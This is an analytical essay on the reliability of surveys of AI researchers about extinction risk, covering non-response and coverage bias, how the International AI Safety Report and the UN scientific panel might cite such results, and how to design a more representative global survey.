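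Her first argument is that the invitation was too vague for most people to decide whether to reply based on their views about extinction. Only 492 people looked at the questions and left, which limits the bias they could have caused. If all 492 were unworried, the 38% would fall to 32%, and the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 49%, which would push the median just below 5%. So in the worst case, this group alone could change the headline result. But it is unlikely that all 492 were unworried, since many probably left before the page that mentioned extinction.

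Grace also considers a worst case for people who dropped out later, in which the least concerned 5% of respondents left before the end and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the last extinction question. The median would still be 5%. This calculation is sound and settles the question for people who started answering, but far more people never opened the email.

Some nonrespondents will have declined because of their opinions. Grace polled people who refused, and the twelve replies suggested that 10% did so for this reason. She says that even if this were right, the effect would be small. If a tenth of nonrespondents were all unworried and the rest had the same views as the respondents, the true share of worried researchers would be 35% instead of 38%. But the poll was too small to rule out that nearly half of nonrespondents were unworried in this way, which would make the true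 share about 22%.

Her second argument is that the median was 5% among respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. A related calculation supports her. Even if all of the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject were worried, removing them would leave 31% of the rest worried. Removing them all would overcorrect, because a fair sample would include some researchers with that interest.

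This is good evidence against activists having flooded the survey, but it doesn't rule out a weaker bias. Among people who have barely thought about the subject, those who find the future of AI exciting or troubling may be a little more willing to spend 16 minutes on the survey than those who find it dull. A gap in reply rates of less than five percentage points would be enough to push the median below 5%, and it could arise without anyone having strong views.

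It would help to know how many people in the less interested group were worried, as well as their median. The appendix table gives the doubtful 71% for people who had thought a lot about the subject and 34% for those who had thought little, but these figures also conflict with the overall 38%. They imply that about 1,000 of the 1,734 people in the two groups were worried. Since 38% of all 2,704 respondents is only about 1,030, almost nobody in the remaining group, who had thought about the subject a moderate amount, could have been worried. Neither side can use the table until AI Impacts explains or corrects it.

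In the third argument, Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would find AI to be "sooner and more risky", because people educated in Asia replied less often, expected HLMI sooner and had a higher median on the extinction question. The direction is probably right for the extinction question, but there is less reason to believe it for the 38%, since people educated in Asia had the same 5% median as everyone else for extremely bad outcomes. The effect is also small, as the weighting showed, and can't offset a bias of five or ten points in the other direction.

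The share of respondents who were worried fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and chance can't explain a drop that large. If nobody's views had changed, worried people's response rate relative to everyone else's must have been 1.5 times as high in 2022 as in 2023. That should also have raised the 2022 answers to the extinction questions, but these were almost the same in both rounds, with a mean answer to the general question of 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. A sudden change in who replied therefore probably doesn't explain the drop. Both rounds could still be biased, because this comparison can't detect a bias that was the same size in each.

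On balance, Grace's arguments are stronger against a large bias than against a moderate one. The 38% would fall to 17% only if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, and nothing in the evidence suggests a gap that large. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 is quite possible in either direction, and none of the arguments rules it out.

### Both errors together

Both kinds of error affect the same number, so they have to be combined. If worried authors were up to 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others, or the reverse, the true worried share among the authors AI Impacts invited is between 29% and 48%. If those authors are 13% of the field, and the worried share among everyone else is ten points higher or lower than theirs, the share for the whole field could be anywhere from 20% to 57%.

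This range comes from two assumptions, which readers can replace with their own. If researchers outside the six venues differed by 20 points instead of ten, the range would be 12% to 65%. It is not a confidence interval, so it has no probability attached.

The middle of the range is still close to the published figure, because the errors can cancel. If worried authors were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true worried share among invited authors is 29%. If the share is also ten points higher among researchers who were never invited, the share for the whole field is 38%.

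## Can an international assessment present these results as global expert opinion?

People who write scientific reports for governments have to decide whether to present an uncertain figure like the 38% as the view of the world's AI experts, print it with a description of who answered, or leave it out.

### The two assessments

The governments behind the *International AI Safety Report* asked for a shared body of evidence about general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of tasks. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues cover only the risks that arise with the most capable systems.

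The UN's panel has a broader job. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote and asked for a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full one in 2027.

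| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A chair and 33 named writers | 40 members with three-year terms |
| What governments do | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Latest report | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
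| What the writers say about agreement | Contributors "differ on some points" | "Broad consensus" among members |

More than 100 experts, including advisers, contributed to the safety report. The 29 countries include China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States. The 33 writers are less widely spread, and none lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

The safety report and the UN panel share some of their experts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel. If both reports reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

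Neither group is instructed to report what most experts think. The General Assembly asked the UN panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research", and the resolution does not contain the words "consensus" or "disagreement". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) nevertheless describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. The panel's interpretation is sensible, since synthesising research requires explaining where it conflicts. The panel may cite ESPAI, because published surveys are existing research. The General Assembly did not ask members to run a survey themselves, although they may consult outside experts informally.

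Bengio's team has the looser aim of supporting a scientific understanding that countries share. Its contributors don't have to agree with the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that support it.

So neither mandate requires a statement about what the world's AI experts believe, and authors who make one need evidence for it.

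### Assessing evidence instead of opinion

An international assessment can avoid the problem by leaving out polls. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since the late 1980s, doesn't poll climate scientists to establish facts about the climate. Its authors rate their confidence in their main findings from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. They use separate terms for probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%.

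There is a good argument for an international AI assessment to describe the evidence instead of polling researchers. Suppose that 2,778 researchers have formed their views on deceptive AI systems from the same ten experiments. Counting the researchers adds no evidence beyond those experiments and doesn't show whether the experiments were any good. If a government reads an account of the experiments, it can ask its own scientists to check them, wherever the experimenters live, whereas it can only accept or ignore a poll result.

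Rating confidence by evidence and agreement, as the IPCC does, works well where experiments exist. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on risks from future AI capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A claim about human extinction would have limited evidence and low agreement, so authors would have to label almost any answer "low confidence". That label would be honest, but a minister could not learn from it whether informed people think the chance is nearer to one in a thousand or one in ten.

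An assessment that leaves out polls can still make claims about expert opinion. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without citing a survey. The UN panel writes that AI systems achieved gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than "many experts had predicted", citing the *International AI Safety Report*. Both statements are probably true, but readers can't tell from them who the experts were, where they worked or how many disagreed. By contrast, critics of ESPAI can dispute its figures because Grace and colleagues published their methods.

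The IPCC made an exception in its sixth assessment, using a structured survey of ice-sheet specialists as one source for its highest projections of sea-level rise. It labelled those projections "low confidence". An AI assessment could likewise use ESPAI as a weak source on a question that has few better ones.

### Choosing experts for their knowledge

People who see experts as informants, as the crop reporters of 1862 were, think an assessment should choose them for what they know or how well they forecast, rather than for how well they represent the field. A patient with a rare disease, for example, would rather hear from three doctors who have treated it than from a random sample of the world's doctors. On this view, even a perfectly representative survey of the world's AI researchers would include mostly the wrong people.

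Forecasting skill has the advantage of being measurable. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the answers of experts and superforecasters separately, so readers can compare people who know the subject with people who have a good forecasting record. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

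The answer to that question will become clear, possibly soon. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Someone will have to decide whether this counts as restricting a first public release. Once the institute has scored a few dozen such forecasts, it can show which of its panellists forecast well, whatever country they live in. Bengio and colleagues already use forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the institute.

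For questions whose answers will be known within a few years, this is a better source of expert judgement than a large poll. It helps much less with extinction, since nobody has a record of forecasting that.

Knowledge of AI's effects also depends on place. The UN panel cites one study in which employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, and another that found almost no effect on employment in Denmark. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. To show how safeguards can fail to fit local conditions, the UN panel describes an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile-money services in local languages. An engineer in California who knows a lot about language models may not know about such a scam.

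How much experts' regions matter depends on the question. Technical knowledge should count most in judging whether engineers can stop a model from deceiving its testers, because the answer is the same in every country. But the harms a government should deal with first vary by country, so experts chosen for their knowledge of those priorities would have to come from many countries.

Even a well-chosen group of forecasters would not justify the phrase "global expert opinion". An assessment that used their estimates should attribute them to forecasters with good records.

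### Missing regions

Critics can object to the word "global" because the surveys have very few respondents from Africa or Latin America, and a caveat would not make up for the missing opinions.

These critics can also quote the UN panel itself to argue against using the surveys in its name. The panel warns that the evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that policy built on the existing economic studies may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Surveys of AI researchers have the same skew. If the panel criticised economic research for this but presented ESPAI's 5% as the world's opinion, it would be holding the surveys to a lower standard.

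Caveats also get lost. In its summary, the UN panel wrote that AI agents, systems that act towards goals with little supervision, will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks *if* the present rate of improvement continues. UN News' *The science is here*, published on the day of the launch, listed this among the panel's warnings without the "if". If the UN's own news service can omit such an important condition, newspapers can't be relied on to keep a footnote about a survey's six conference venues.

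These are good reasons not to call the figures global, but weaker reasons to discard them. The panel kept the American and Danish employment studies even though each covered only one country. It named the countries and used the difference between their results as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in different places. It could likewise report the ESPAI figures and say who answered the survey.

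### Three sentences an assessment might print

How much a survey can support depends on the exact wording, and three candidate sentences show the range.

**"Most AI experts worldwide think X."** An assessment can safely say this only if the majority among respondents would remain a majority after correcting for the errors described in the last section. If we again assume that people who hold the view were 1.5 times as likely to reply, that ESPAI's list covers 13% of the field, and that the view is ten points less common outside the list, then about 68% of respondents must hold the view for most of the field to hold it. If the view is 20 points less common outside the list, the threshold rises to about 76%.

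The findings people most want to quote fall short of this. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, a majority so small that a slight error could reverse it. Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, right at the lower threshold.

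A more lopsided result would be much safer to generalize. If 90% of ESPAI's respondents agreed on something, most of the field would still agree even if the view were 40 points less common outside the survey's list. An assessment can therefore present a view as global expert opinion when nearly everyone holds it, and "AI will continue to improve" may well be such a view. It can't do this for questions that divide researchers, which are the ones people usually run surveys to learn about.

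"Worldwide" may also mislead readers into thinking that the view is common all over the world. In the earlier invented example of a field spread over ten countries, two countries have 920 of the 1,000 researchers. If 60% of those 920 hold a view, that makes 552 people, a majority of the whole field even if all 80 researchers in the other eight countries reject it.

An international assessment can report the results in the form "Among 2,778 authors at six venues who replied, X." Non-response and coverage errors can't make this statement false, because it describes only the people who answered. It is also enough to refute the claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

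An assessment needs to give the number of people who answered the specific question it cites. Only 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, so citing 2,778 respondents for that result would more than double the real number. The assessment should also give the survey year, since the median answer to that question doubled between 2023 and 2024.

The UN panel is imprecise about this kind of detail when it cites a survey in its section on the economy. Its main text describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, and gives a median of about 1.2% a year for AI's contribution to American productivity by 2030. A reader would take this as the median of all four groups, but in a footnote the panel calls it the economists' median and describes it as productivity growth rather than AI's contribution to it. The panel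 names the country and the scenario, which is good practice, but doesn't say how many people answered or where they lived.

The sentence about 2,778 authors is true, but it can still mislead unless the next sentence explains whom those authors do not represent. Few readers are interested in these particular authors, so they will assume that an assessment quotes them because they represent a larger group.

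**"X is a common view in each region surveyed."** This wording is weaker than a majority claim, but it has to hold in every region. One example is the view that AI has at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer was at least 5% among respondents educated in Asia, in Europe and in North America, so at least half of each group held this view. Even if people who held it were three times as likely to reply as people who didn't, a far larger bias than the evidence suggests, at least a quarter of the invited authors educated in each region would hold it, which most people would call common.

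The wording needs two changes. "Region" should become "region where they took their first degree", since many of the respondents educated in Asia probably worked elsewhere. "Surveyed" should require a minimum number of respondents, or it would include Africa because of the one African resident in Dreksler's survey. A minimum of 100 would be precise enough for a word as loose as "common", since chance alone would put a share of 50% out by up to about ten points either way. ESPAI's 72 respondents from the rest of the world would not meet that minimum, but the 340 or so people working in China who answered O'Donovan's survey would.

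With those changes, the sentence suits a panel documenting consensus and disagreement. It shows that a worry isn't limited to researchers educated in one part of the world, without relying on an exact percentage, which the surveys can't provide.

### Wording that the evidence supports

For the question about long-run effects, an assessment could print the following.

In October 2023, 58% of 2,704 researchers who had recently published at six AI venues gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, assuming machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. This does not show what AI experts worldwide think, because about one in seven of the researchers invited replied, and fewer than one in twenty respondents had earned their first degree outside Asia, Europe and North America.

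It gives the share of respondents instead of the median because the press can easily turn "the median was 5%" into "experts say there is a 5% chance", as it did in 2024. It states the assumption about machines in the same sentence as the result because the answers make no sense without it. The caveat is in the main text, where a journalist will reach it before the next finding.

If a summary for ministers has room for only one sentence, it could be "Many published AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, but no survey shows what share of the world's AI experts agree." "Many" is vague, but over 1,500 respondents gave such an answer, and a caveat in the same sentence is hard to cut without anyone noticing.

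The same care would improve statements that don't come from a survey. If authors write "most experts expect" because they and their colleagues all expect it, they could write "we expect". Readers can look up the authors, which they can't do with "most experts".

### A panel chosen by region

Like the surveyed researchers, the UN panel's members are not a representative sample of the world's experts, even though they were chosen by region. A defender of the panel might still argue that it can speak for those experts without surveys because its members come from every region. The UN emphasizes this regional membership, and its press release for the preliminary report calls the report the first global scientific assessment of AI.

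Eight of the panel's 40 members (20%) are from African countries, two (5%) are from China and two (5%) are from the United States. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so China's share can't exceed 5%. That is lower than its 8% of respondents in O'Donovan's survey, so anyone who thinks 8% is too low can't regard the panel as a correction. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, so 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on the panel.

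The limit of two also applies to nationality, not residence. A Senegalese researcher at an American university would count towards Senegal. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak officially for their countries, let alone for the researchers who live there.

The panel's 40 members are not a random sample either. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Although the panel was regionally balanced, a representative of the United States, which builds most of the leading models, complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it. The representative also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

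As a poll, the panel would be far worse than ESPAI. But unlike survey respondents, its members can question each other, reject a weak study and notice what is missing. The preliminary report describes how machine translation for Tigrinya speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". A panel without African members might have missed this case, though nobody can prove that.

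An assessment can also recruit people whom surveys miss. Thomas Dietterich, who declined ESPAI's invitation in 2023 because he disliked its questions, is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. Industry researchers were less likely than others to answer ESPAI, but reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on drafts of the report. No one tallies these contributors' opinions, so their involvement can improve the report but doesn't show how common any opinion is.

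The IPCC has tried for decades to make its authors more geographically balanced. In 2018, it announced that 44% of the authors chosen for its sixth assessment came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 37% for the fifth. More than four-fifths of the world's people live in those countries. The UN panel's first membership is slightly more balanced, with roughly half from such countries.

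IPCC authors and UN panel members both assess published research. If most of that research comes from rich countries, their assessments will reflect that imbalance, however balanced their own membership is. They can point out the imbalance, as the UN panel does, but if they correct for it from their own experience, they can no longer claim to be summarising research.

The panel's critics add that regional balance is of little use if readers can't see where members differ. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. Its members describe the report as a broad consensus that none of them has to endorse in full. They don't explain how many members it takes to make a consensus, or what happens to minority views. Tucker and colleagues think that disagreement is normal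 among 40 people from different disciplines and regions. They want the panel to print competing views with the basis for each, and to adopt terms that show how confident it is, much as the IPCC does. (Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.)

This criticism is about half right. The panel reports disagreement between studies. Its economic section covers forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years as well as a scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel also lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. But the report doesn't show whether the members disagree with one another about, for example, the risk of losing control of AI systems. The General Assembly wanted members from different regions, and the report doesn't show whether their regions affected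 their views.

Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of the panel's best-known members. If so, balanced membership didn't produce balanced priorities. The evidence is mixed. Three of the eight findings in the panel's main section are about subjects the critics consider neglected: unequal access to AI's inputs and benefits, countries that can't influence how AI develops, and human rights. But both co-chairs dwell on catastrophe in their press release statements, which more people will read than the findings.

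Governments could press for balance themselves, as they do at the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Every country therefore has a say in the wording, which gives the summary more political authority than any survey could have. But Tucker and colleagues consider this procedure the IPCC's most serious independence problem, because a government can weaken a finding it dislikes. The UN panel's members say they had full discretion over the content of their preliminary report. It is not yet clear whether governments will interfere with the full report in 2027.

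The panel could answer part of the criticism by polling its own members anonymously. If all 40 gave their estimates, there would be no coverage error or non-response, because the panel would be the entire target population. Readers could look up who is on the panel, and a result such as "thirty of our 40 members think X" would show how much disagreement the phrase "broad consensus" hides. The poll would still reveal very little about regional views, since two members from China can't show what Chinese researchers think.

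## What would a more representative survey require?

The organisers of a more representative survey would first define an AI researcher, then build a list of people who fit the definition. Organisers so far have started with a convenient list of authors. The new survey would also need to sample each region separately, to get enough respondents from countries such as China and Nigeria, and test the questionnaire in several languages to check that people understand it. Most of this is routine for pollsters, and paying respondents need not cost more than AI Impacts has already spent. The hard part would be recruiting company staff, including those at frontier labs, and getting candid answers from people who can't speak freely.

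### Deciding whom the survey describes

A definition that doesn't depend on any list might be "people who spent at least half of their working time in the past year developing, testing or studying AI methods, whoever employs them and whether or not they publish". Every phrase is open to argument. The "half" threshold would exclude a radiologist who uses AI tools every day. The word "studying" would include a sociologist who writes about chatbots, whom an organiser would exclude if they wanted only people able to judge technical claims.

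The organisers should publish which population they will survey before they send the first invitation, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the population after seeing the answers. Grace and colleagues did something similar in 2023, when they publicly registered their survey and analysis plan in advance.

The invitation list can be broader than the definition of an AI researcher, because an opening question can screen out people who don't fit. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents how far their jobs involved AI, and 4.7% said "slightly" and 32 people "not at all". If the definition had required "mostly", the team could have dropped a quarter of its respondents and still had about 3,200. Screening can't add people who were never invited, so it is better to include a doubtful source of names than to leave it out.

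The definition should also specify how to classify people by region and employer. Organisers could sort people by the country where they work, since papers usually give an address, and then ask each respondent where they took their first degree and who employs them now. With all three answers, readers could distinguish researchers who took their first degree in Asia from those who work there.

### Building the list

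The organisers would have to merge several partial lists.

| Source | Whom it adds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open bibliographic databases, such as OpenAlex | Authors in many countries and fields, well beyond the leading conferences | People who don't publish, and some who publish in languages other than English |
| Chinese-language indexes, such as CNKI | Authors who write only in Chinese | Engineers who write no papers |
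| Regional meetings, such as Deep Learning Indaba in Africa and Khipu in Latin America | Students and practitioners with few papers or none | People who could not get a place or afford the trip |
| Professional societies | Working engineers and teachers | Anyone who doesn't join |
| Employers and professional networks | Company staff who never publish | Staff of firms that refuse, and people with few contacts |

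The databases and the Chinese indexes would probably add the most names for the least work, because the organisers could search them without anyone's help. Neither would add many people from industry. An engineer in Shenzhen who writes only for colleagues would not appear in any index, so the organisers would have to find them through an employer, a society or an acquaintance.

Societies, conference organizers and employers can't simply give surveyors their members' addresses, and in many countries privacy law would forbid it. They could send the invitations themselves, with a separate numbered link for each person. The surveyor would then know how many people received a link and how many used it, without learning any names. An open link posted to a mailing list is easier to arrange, but nobody can calculate a response rate from it.

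Some evidence suggests that the institutional route works for company staff. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*, a catalogue of earlier polls, describes one whose author reached people at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations through a representative at each. About 117 people received that survey and 44 (38%) answered. In another, 75 of 135 researchers (56%) at AI safety and governance organisations replied. Both rates are far above ESPAI's, but both surveys asked people who already worked on the long-term effects or safety of AI about their own subject. An engineer who tunes advertising software has less reason to reply. In the first survey, the representatives also decided who received the questions. An employer that distrusts a survey could pass it only to staff it trusts, so the organisers should specify who is eligible and ask how many people are in each category.

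Many people will be on several lists. If the organisers drew one name in ten from each of three lists without merging them, someone on a single list would have a 10% chance of an invitation and someone on all three would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³), so well-connected researchers would again be overrepresented. The organisers should therefore merge the lists first, matching people by email address, by ORCID (an identification number that researchers can register for themselves) and by name together with employer and co-authors. Names alone are unreliable, partly because a researcher's name may be in the Latin alphabet on one list and in Chinese characters on another.

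Any method of matching people across sources will make mistakes. Treating two people as one removes one of them from the survey, and failing to match one person's two entries doubles that person's chance of selection. As a check, the questionnaire could ask respondents which sources they appear in.

The overlap between lists also gives a rough idea of how many people are on neither. Suppose a database has 600 researchers in some region and a meeting has 300 attendees from it, with 150 people on both lists. Half of the attendees are in the database, so the database probably has about half of the region's researchers. That makes about 1,200 in all (600 × 300 / 150), of whom the two lists name only 750. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

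The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Researchers who go to meetings probably also publish more, in which case the true number is above 1,200. An estimate that is probably too low is still more useful than none, and repeating the calculation in every region would give a first set of population shares.

### How many replies, and from where

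The number of replies needed to estimate a share follows from the precision the organisers want:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here *n* is the number of replies, *p* is the share of people who hold the view, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The required *n* is largest when *p* is 0.5. In that case, a margin of five percentage points gives an *n* of 384.2, so the survey needs 385 replies. Halving the margin requires four times as many replies, and a margin of ten points requires 97.

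The formula applies separately to each group that the organisers want to describe. With six regions (for example China, the rest of Asia with Oceania, Europe, North America, Latin America, and Africa with the Middle East), they would need 385 replies from each, or 2,310 in total, which is fewer than ESPAI got in 2023. Results from two regions would have to differ by about seven points before the organisers could rule out chance. Rare opinions would be harder to measure, since a view held by 3% of researchers would appear in only about 12 replies per region.

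The number of invitations needed depends on the response rate, and the published rates make that number look too small. At AI Impacts' 15%, 385 replies take about 2,570 invitations, and at the 7.6% reported by O'Donovan's team they take about 5,070. But the 15% leaves out dead addresses, and the 7.6% counts people who only started the survey. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues ran a survey, published as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), that invited authors at the six ESPAI venues. The invitations told them only that the questions were about AI, yet just 6.2% of those who received one ended up in the sample. The table uses the share of invited people whose answers the organisers kept.

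| Survey | Share of invited people kept | Invitations for 385 replies | Invitations for six regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 13.5% | 2,860 | 17,100 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 8.0% | 4,840 | 29,100 |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 6.2% | 6,210 | 37,300 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4.3% | 8,990 | 54,000 |

Some regions may not have that many researchers. Suppose a region has 2,000 and the organisers invite all of them. At the 2023 ESPAI response rate, about 270 would reply and the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, slightly smaller than the formula gives because 270 is a sizeable share of 2,000. At the lowest rate in the table, 86 would reply and the margin would be about ten points. The organisers can't make up for a low response rate in a small region by inviting more people, so they should spend more on reminders, translation and local help there than elsewhere.

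Equal numbers from each region would not match the population, so the organisers would have to weight the replies before giving a world figure. If the six regions had 35%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the world's AI researchers, each respondent in the largest would count 2.1 times and each respondent in the smallest 0.24 times. Unequal weights would reduce the effective sample size from 2,310 to about 1,600 and raise the world figure's margin of error from 2.0 percentage points to 2.4. However, the smallest region's margin would be about five points, compared with ten in a proportional sample of the same size, which would include only 92 people from that region.

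No respondent in this design would count as much more than two people, whereas weighting Dreksler's survey would have required counting its only African respondent as 16.

A more representative survey would also need enough replies from industry in each region. Estimating the views of company staff and other researchers separately in each region, to within five points, would take 4,620 replies. It would be cheaper to ensure that at least 97 of each region's 385 replies come from company staff, which would give a ten-point margin of error for that group without increasing payments to respondents. Those replies would need their own weights if company staff made up more or less than a quarter of the region's researchers. Staff at frontier labs should be a separate group so that their answers aren't obscured by those of other industry respondents.

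At $50 each, 2,310 replies would cost $115,500. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results put that round's payments at $138,000 and doubted that the survey was worth it. Covering six regions properly would cost less than that, mainly because the replies would be spread differently. However, each region needs 385 answers to each question. ESPAI showed its general extinction question to about half of its respondents, and a survey that split its questions the same way would need twice as many people and cost $231,000.

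### Getting candid answers

Payment has the best evidence of any measure. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a 2023 pilot with 1,003 people each in the paid and unpaid groups. The paid group's higher response is convincing because chance would seldom produce a gap of more than three points between groups that large. However, the comparison lasted only four days, so the gap may partly reflect paid people replying sooner. The pilot also provides little evidence about small regions, because a region with 2% of the list would have had about 20 people in each group.

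Paying respondents is also a nuisance. AI Impacts used a payment service that determined from each respondent's internet address whether they could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities. Katja Grace calls sending $50 to 2,000 people in many countries and banking systems "miserable". In some countries, ESPAI respondents could only choose a donation. A local university might solve that problem if it could pay people in their own currency.

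Translation could raise the number of replies, but it could also change the answers. ESPAI's questions are hard even for people who publish in English at leading conferences. In 2023 the team had to throw out some forecasts from 206 people, about one in 13 of those whose forecasts it checked. Their probabilities fell for later dates, which is impossible for an event that can't be undone. ESPAI's two ways of asking for the date of HLMI also gave answers 17 years apart. A slightly different phrase in Chinese or Portuguese could easily produce a similar gap, which readers would mistake for a difference between regions.

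AI Impacts tests its questions by having people say aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. Organisers would need to repeat this for each language version, with people who work in that language every day. They could also measure the effect of translation by randomly assigning respondents who read both English and Chinese to one of the two versions. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the wording.

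The same kind of experiment would show whether translation raises the response rate. The organisers could send the invitation in English to 1,000 researchers in China and in Chinese to another 1,000, and they would have an answer within a couple of weeks for the price of one translator. They could also test a local sender by having a Chinese university send half of the invitations. AI Impacts saw no clear effect when it varied the organisations named on its 2022 invitations, but all of those were British or American institutions that many researchers elsewhere may never have heard of.

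Even when organisers promise anonymity, a table showing one respondent who is from an African country, works at a company and has 15 years in the field may identify that person to every colleague. They can avoid this by merging small groups and leaving identifying details out of the published answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers collected answers anonymously and let participants choose whether to be named as contributors. Many chose to be named, and some are among the authors. Authorship can reward participants without a bank transfer, but it works only for panels of a few hundred.

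When an honest answer could harm someone, survey researchers sometimes use a method called randomised response. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was prompted by the coin, but researchers can still estimate the true share. If 60% of people say "yes", about 50 points came from the coin and the other ten came from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20%. The method makes the estimate less precise. With 385 replies, the margin of error grows from four points to about ten. Respondents also have to trust the method, and those who distrust the survey may not.

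Finally, the organisers should study the people who don't reply. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Suppose 13.5% of those invited replied and, as in ESPAI, 38% of those who replied were worried. The organisers then pick 300 of the others at random, offer them $200 each and telephone them in their own language. If 150 answer and 28% of these are worried, the estimate for everyone invited falls to about 29% (0.135 × 38 + 0.865 × 28), give or take six points. The payments would cost $30,000. The follow-up would miss the 150 who still refused, but it would provide data on how people who ignore the emails differ from those who reply.

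AI Impacts' experience with $100 payments in 2022 suggests that paying researchers more may not be enough by itself. Telephoning them could matter more than the payment.

### Precedents in other sciences

Biologists have surveyed a scattered profession worldwide. In *Expert perspectives on global biodiversity loss and its drivers and impacts*, Isbell, Balvanera and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who had been corresponding authors on journal papers about biodiversity in the past decade. They received 3,331 replies from people living in 113 countries, while the 3,765 respondents who told O'Donovan's team where they worked named 92 countries.

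An international team of biologists wrote the questions so that people with different languages and surroundings would understand them. Respondents answered about the species and habitats they knew best. They estimated that about 30% of species (range 16% to 50%) have been threatened with extinction or died out since 1500. They expected this to reach 37% by 2100 if present trends continue, or 25% if countries greatly increased conservation now. Of the respondents, 96% thought that worldwide losses are reducing what ecosystems do and what people get from them.

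Women and researchers from the Global South gave higher estimates of past biodiversity losses and the resulting harm, and recommended spending less of the conservation budget on new protected areas. But all the groups ranked the causes of the losses in a similar order. Patricia Balvanera, a co-author in Mexico, says in the University of Minnesota's *Diverse perspectives on biodiversity* that the survey gives "a voice to underrepresented experts".

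Isbell and colleagues think this may be partly because these groups disproportionately study the most threatened species and habitats. If so, leaving these groups out would have removed knowledge as well as opinions, and the world estimate would have been too low. The paper doesn't show that the higher estimates are right. The team found no systematic difference between the estimates and the International Union for Conservation of Nature's assessments for well-studied groups of species, but many respondents will already have known those assessments.

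Such a survey can add to an international assessment, as the example of insects shows. The widely quoted figure of a million threatened species rests on the assumption that 10% of insect species are threatened. The 629 respondents who study land or freshwater invertebrates, most of which are insects, estimated the share at about 30%. Neither number is secure, because scientists have formally assessed fewer than 0.2% of insect species, but the gap is a reason to re-examine the 10% assumption.

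The precedent supports including missing groups of AI researchers, but it doesn't show which way their answers would move the results. A biologist in a tropical country sees different forests from one in Germany, whereas an AI researcher in Nairobi can use much the same models as one in Berlin. Answers seem more likely to differ on questions about jobs, languages and access than on whether engineers can control a very capable system. In a small parallel, women in O'Donovan's survey were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry about AI (8% against 4%).

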